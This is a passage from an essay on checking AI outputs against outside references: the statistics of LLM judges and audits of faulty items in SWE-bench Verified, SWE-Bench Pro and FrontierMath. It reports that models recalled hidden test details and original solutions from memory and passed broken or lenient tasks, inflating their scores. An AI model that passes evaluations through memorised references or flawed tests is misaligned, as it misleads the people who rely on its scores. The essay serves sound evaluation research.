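| Oracle | Semantic correctness | Causal correctness | Objective correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution and tests | For the cases tested, if the requester chose the expected results | What the program does, but not what follows when people act on its output | Calculations, but not the truth of the data |
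| Proof checker | No, because the formal statement may be a mistranslation | Only what follows from the stated causal assumptions | Mathematical claims, but not facts about the world |
| Measurement | No | Only with further assumptions | The quantity measured, within the instrument's error |
| Experiment | No | The average effect under the conditions tested | The outcomes recorded, but not whether they are desirable |
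| Reference answers | If they come from the requester | If they come from experiments | The questions listed |
| Independent implementations | Reveal an ambiguity if their authors read the request differently | No | Errors that the versions don't share |
| Expert judgement | Yes, if the expert is the requester | An informed opinion, which may rest on earlier trials | Facts in the expert's field, and the goal if the expert has authority over it |
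| Another model | Can point out an ambiguity but not settle it | What it has learned from text or been told | Slips, and facts that the first model lacks |

The hospital's question falls under more than one row of the table. The managers have to say what they mean by "stay", a trial has to establish what the drug does, somebody has to compare a sample of the recorded dates with the patients' original files, and someone with the authority has to decide how many readmissions are acceptable. The assistant can run the query and coordinate the rest, and a proof checker could confirm its calculations, but neither can replace these four inputs.

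Some oracles are better at finding errors than at certifying that there are none. A single failed test shows that a program's output and the expected output differ, but passing a thousand tests doesn't show that the program works on untested cases. Easy-to-run oracles of this sort, including other models, can help a user a lot in deciding where to look for errors.

### Experts who know the question

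Research papers are difficult to check because no test can show whether a paper makes a worthwhile contribution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had AI agents work on them for six days with $3,000 of model credit. The researchers who wrote those papers, and so had unusually relevant knowledge, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

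The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. They objected, among other things, that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results.

These authors had worked on the questions for months and knew findings that were not yet on the web, so they had information that the agents and ordinary reviewers lacked. Ordinary review is much less consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

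The original authors were not ideal oracles either. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study covered only two papers, so it can't show how often agents would fail at such work. A rejection doesn't mean every claim in a paper is false, since reviewers also consider clarity and importance.

The agents also had instructions to get reviews from less expert judges, which were other AI systems, including an outside reviewing tool. Over dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and continued with research directions that weren't working.

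## How much outside reference is needed, and what if it is wrong

Few experts know a question well enough to give trustworthy verdicts on it, while a model can judge many outputs cheaply. A common compromise is to have a model judge every output and people check a small sample. The sample can correct the model's verdicts on average, but how many human verdicts this saves depends on how well the model judges, and any errors in the human verdicts carry over into the correction.

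### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the hospital's managers want to know what share q of the assistant's outputs are right. A judge passes a share a of the right outputs and a share b of the wrong ones, so the share it passes overall is

pass rate = aq + b(1 − q).

Solving for q gives

q = (pass rate − b)/(a − b).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models, and shows that a judge's raw pass rate can be higher or lower than the judged model's true accuracy. If a judge passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, its pass rate overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any better model.

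The invented self-check from the central argument had a = 0.95 and b = 0.80. If it passes 90.5% of the assistant's outputs, the assistant seems to be right nine times in ten, but the formula gives an accuracy of (0.905 − 0.80)/0.15, or 70%. This corrects only the average, so the managers still don't know which approved outputs are wrong.

The formula also magnifies chance variation in the pass rate, because it divides that variation by a − b. The table shows the effect for 500 judged outputs, about 70% of which are right. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a trusted label is an oracle verdict that we assume is right.

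| | Self-check (b = 0.80) | Independent check (b = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Standard error of the pass rate | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error of the corrected accuracy | 8.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Trusted labels that would be as precise | About 27 | About 358 |

The last row uses √(q(1 − q)/n), the standard error of n trusted labels on their own. By this measure, 500 self-check verdicts are worth no more than 27 expert verdicts.

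Even that is generous, because the table assumes that we know a and b exactly. To estimate them, somebody has to run the judge on outputs already known to be right or wrong, and this takes trusted labels too. With m₁ right and m₀ wrong outputs for this purpose, n judged outputs and a pass rate of r, the squared standard error is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − q)²b(1 − b)/m₀ + q²a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)².

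With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, the standard error rises from 8.7 to 15.6 points for the self-check and from 2.4 to 3.2 points for the independent check. Judging more outputs reduces only the first term, so the self-check's standard error would still be about 13 points after a million outputs.

Experts could also grade 200 randomly chosen outputs and report the share that were right, without using the judge. The standard error would be 3.2 points, the same as with the independent check. The correction saves labels only if the managers can reuse a and b, for example to evaluate next year's assistant without new labels.

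Reusing the judge's two rates for a new system is risky. Lee and colleagues prove that the formula still works when the new system is right more or less often than the old one, but only if those rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that they may not, and recommends against sharing them between models without a specific justification. Suppose next year's assistant is also right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the independent check now passes 30% of them instead of 10%. The pass rate rises to 75.5%, and the formula with the old rates gives an accuracy of 77%, so the managers would see a seven-point improvement even though accuracy hadn't changed.

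*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimate that allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs. This helps if the judge is weaker on one subject than on another, but somebody still has to measure its reliability on each.

### Combining cheap verdicts with trusted labels

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids having to estimate a and b. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to use a model's predictions in statistics without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. It needs a random sample of outputs with trusted labels and a larger number with only the judge's verdicts. The basic estimate is

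share right in the sample + (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − judge's pass rate in the sample).

Suppose experts grade 200 outputs and find 150 of them right, or 75%. The independent check passes 148 of the 200, or 74%, but only 69.5% of the ungraded outputs. The sample therefore seems to contain more good outputs than usual. Subtracting the difference of 4.5 points from 75% gives an estimate of 70.5%, which is much closer to the true 70%.

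A judge's general leniency doesn't bias this estimate, because it raises both pass rates equally, but a judge whose verdicts are only weakly related to correctness adds noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the bracketed term by a weight λ. This estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as one from the trusted labels alone. In our example, when the judge's verdicts are plentiful, the best weight is about 0.84 for the independent check and 0.37 for the self-check.

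Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many labels this method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, cheap verdicts can make each trusted label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, however many verdicts there are. They also proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data, if both the verdicts and the truth are yes or no and the method treats the judge as a black box.

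To estimate the assistant's accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points, the managers would need 525 trusted labels if they used no verdicts. Unlimited verdicts from the self-check would reduce that to about 496, and unlimited verdicts from the independent check would reduce it to about 150. The ceiling on the reduction is therefore a factor of 1.06 for the self-check and 3.5 for the independent check. Halving the standard error to one point would take four times as many labels in each case.

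### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The main theorem in this work limits how many trusted labels a judge can save when it is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. Let the judge's *agreement* be the share of its verdicts that match the truth. If the agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy, then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

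Under this condition, the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the mistakes it is supposed to find. This is typical when a new model outperforms every model available to judge it.

The theorem doesn't cover either check in our example, because both are more accurate than the assistant, which is right 70% of the time. The self-check's verdicts match the truth 72.5% of the time and the independent check's 93.5%. The self-check still saves almost nothing, so being more accurate than the assistant does not guarantee a saving. A judge that passed every answer would match the truth 70% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information.

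Now suppose the assistant improves until it is right 95% of the time, while the independent check keeps the same two rates. The check's agreement is now 94.75%, so the theorem applies, and the ceiling falls from 3.5 to 1.7. There are now fewer wrong outputs to find, and a larger share of the check's rejections are mistakes.

In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues found that the saving was usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ceiling on the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the ceiling somewhat, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

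Dorner and colleagues acknowledge several ways around the theorem. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a matrix product, a judge can be right far more often than the model it evaluates. A specialised judge may also have plenty of training data. In the corresponding theorem for graded scores, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit from two to four. Sampling easy and hard questions separately can also help, though in their tests it rarely saved more than half of the labels when the evaluated model was among the best.

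### Giving the judge an answer to compare with

Another approach is to improve each verdict by giving the judge a correct answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) studies judges with and without human-written reference answers. One of its questions asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership in another company. A judge that doesn't know how the equity method works may not be able to tell a good answer from a fluent wrong one.

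Judges were less reliable on questions they could not answer correctly themselves, even when their overall agreement with human graders was high. A correct reference answer reduced this problem. A small model with good references agreed with the human graders more than a much stronger model with references written by a model.

The reference gives the judge information it lacks, so it can lower the share of wrong answers that pass, while the correction formula only estimates that share. Using a reference requires one trusted answer for every question, but the same answer can be used to score any number of models. An error in that answer will affect every model's score.

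### Tests that reject correct programs

Such errors can be common in public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The tests come from a human programmer's original fix.

OpenAI had selected these tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each of which three experts had reviewed independently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second audit, limited to 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

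This is about 82 tasks. The rate among the other 362 tasks may be much lower, since these 138 were chosen for the audit because of o3's failures. But the audit shows that at least 16% of the full set was faulty after three experts had approved each task.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a particular implementation. For example, some tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also checked fixes for two others.

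These are mostly failures of validation. The tests correctly compare a program with the original programmer's choices, but the description requires only a working repair. A model cannot work out an arbitrary function name from the description, so by the central argument it needs outside information to reliably pass a test that checks for that name.

Some models apparently had information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Further tests showed that leading models from three companies could reproduce original solutions or task details from memory. A high score on the benchmark could therefore reflect knowledge of the reference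 rather than programming skill.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It has since withdrawn that advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The audit had three parts:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
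2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgement, which classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
3. Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task separately, and this review classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

The engineers had to form their own opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis, which protected them from copying its mistakes. But they saw only the tasks the filter selected. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults there are missing from both counts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, gives a separate estimate from someone who audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This estimate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose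 tests are too lenient.

Lenient tests are harder to notice, since a wrong program that passes looks like a success. The engineers judged them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. The best models' scores also suggest that models can pass faulty tasks. Their success rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

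### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

Even questions with a single mathematical answer can contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and other experts reviewed. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, it found errors in about one problem in 20.

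In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these reports were valid but planned a thorough human review before changing the scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

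The final figure is about eight times the error rate that the second reviewers found. Epoch may have counted more kinds of error in 2026, so the figures may not be fully comparable. Still, most of the difference is probably due to errors that the earlier reviewers overlooked. Checking one of these problems properly can take an expert hours or days, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may accept a mistaken step in it.

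The models could help here without outside information, because a complete mathematical problem determines its own answer. If a model repeatedly gets a different answer from the official one, reviewers have a reason to look again. In the coding audits, a mismatch between a description and its tests is visible in the text of the task. The models could help less if the reference were a patient's discharge date, which can't be determined by reasoning alone.

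### Do wrong references change the ranking?

FrontierMath scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. We would expect this if the errors affected all models alike. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's answers are wrong and no model ever gives one of those wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 63%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 56%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better model still ranks first.

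The ranking can reverse if the reference makes the same kinds of mistake as weaker models. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a reference is right on 80 of 100 such questions, and two models are also right on those 80. On the other 20, the first model is right on ten and the second is right on all 20, so they have 90 and 100 right answers in total. But when they are graded against the reference, every right answer on those 20 questions counts as an error, so the first model scores 90 and the second scores 80. A model that copied all of the reference's mistakes would score 100.

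Errors in the reference are most dangerous when a model supplies the answers. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, to grade the ten best models of July 2024, and its ranking was very different from the true one. Random misprints in an answer key do much less harm than the same number of plausible mistakes.

### Who checks the oracle?

If an assistant's output needs an outside check, the check seems to need one too, and so on without end. The central argument applies to an oracle too. An expert who has only the hospital's records can't tell whether the drug works either. In practice, people end the series of checks in at least three ways.

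The simplest option is to stop at a convention. Lee and colleagues assume that people can judge whether an answer is correct and that an agreed procedure settles any disagreement, and they treat the resulting human verdict as the truth. That is reasonable when the question is what the managers mean by "stay", but for a question of fact, it changes what the evaluation measures. A score of 90% then means that human graders approved 90% of the answers, and the graders may all be wrong about the same drug.

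A second possibility is to let several imperfect sources correct one another. Surprisingly, this can reveal how accurate each source is without any trusted labels. Suppose three sources answer yes-or-no questions, with errors that are independent of one another and equally common whether the right answer is yes or no. If sources 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability A₁₂, where

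2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give similar equations, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the sources agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions (for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3), one solution is that the sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so we also have to assume that the sources are right more often than not.

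The method fails badly if the errors are not independent. Suppose sources 1 and 2 are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, while source 3 is independent of them and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with source 3 on 66% of questions. Solving the equations gives estimated accuracies of 100% for the copies and 66% for source 3. The method therefore ranks the most accurate source last, and the error cannot be detected from the three agreement rates.

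*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops a more flexible method of this kind. It accounts for features of each task, such as difficulty, so the sources' errors need to be independent only among tasks with the same features. The method uses no trusted labels, while an alternative in the comparison uses 500. Accounting for difficulty removes one reason models fail together, but two models may have learned the same false statement from the same text, whether the question is easy or hard. The paper names the independence assumption as the method's main limitation and describes methods with trusted labels as complementary. A few hundred such labels would also be a good way to test this assumption.

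The third way is to trace a verdict to a measurement standard. A hospital can compare its scales with a reference weight, which a laboratory has compared with a better one, and so on up to a national standard. Each comparison has a known uncertainty, and if these are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a thermometer checked the same way, with an uncertainty of 0.1 degrees in the hospital's own comparison and 0.03 and 0.01 degrees in the next two, the total is about 0.105 degrees, nearly all of it from the hospital's comparison.

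This chain also ends in a convention, because people chose the definitions of the kilogram and the degree. But that convention sets the units and doesn't determine what any particular patient weighs. The user can also see from the chain how far to trust the result. This makes it the best of the three for quantities with an agreed standard, but good research and acceptable readmissions have no standard unit.

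AI evaluations sometimes use a short chain like this, but without known uncertainties. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that a judge's agreement with the combined labels is mostly agreement with another model. Having experts score some of the 39 as well would show how much error the model's labelling adds.

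### When the model is right more often than its reference

Human labels can also be the weakest part of an evaluation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that they may no longer be reliable ground truth in some settings, and that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. A developer who rewards a model for matching such labels will penalise some of its correct answers.

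Suppose a reference is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 950, and their errors are independent. On average they disagree on 140 questions, of which the model is right on 95 and the reference on 45. Always siding with the reference would therefore settle most of the disagreements wrongly. Evaluators can't detect this from the model's score against the reference, because that score would average 86% even if the two accuracies were swapped.

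To find out which of the two sources is better, the evaluators need a third that can settle at least a random sample of the disputes. The third source may not need to answer the questions unaided if it can recognise a mistake that somebody points out or make a new measurement.

The choice of cases to review also matters. If evaluators examine only the questions that a model got wrong, they will find the reference errors that counted against the model but miss those that counted in its favour, such as lenient tests. Their corrections can only raise that model's score, so an increase after an audit does not prove that the new score is accurate.

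Reviewing every disagreement avoids this bias but still misses the errors that the model and the reference share. If their errors were independent, they would share only about five in the example. Suppose instead that 40 of the model's 50 errors are also errors in the reference. There are then only 70 disagreements, and a perfect expert who settled all of them would still leave 40 wrong answers in place. If the expert also checked 100 of the 930 questions on which the model and the reference agree, the expert would find about four of these errors.
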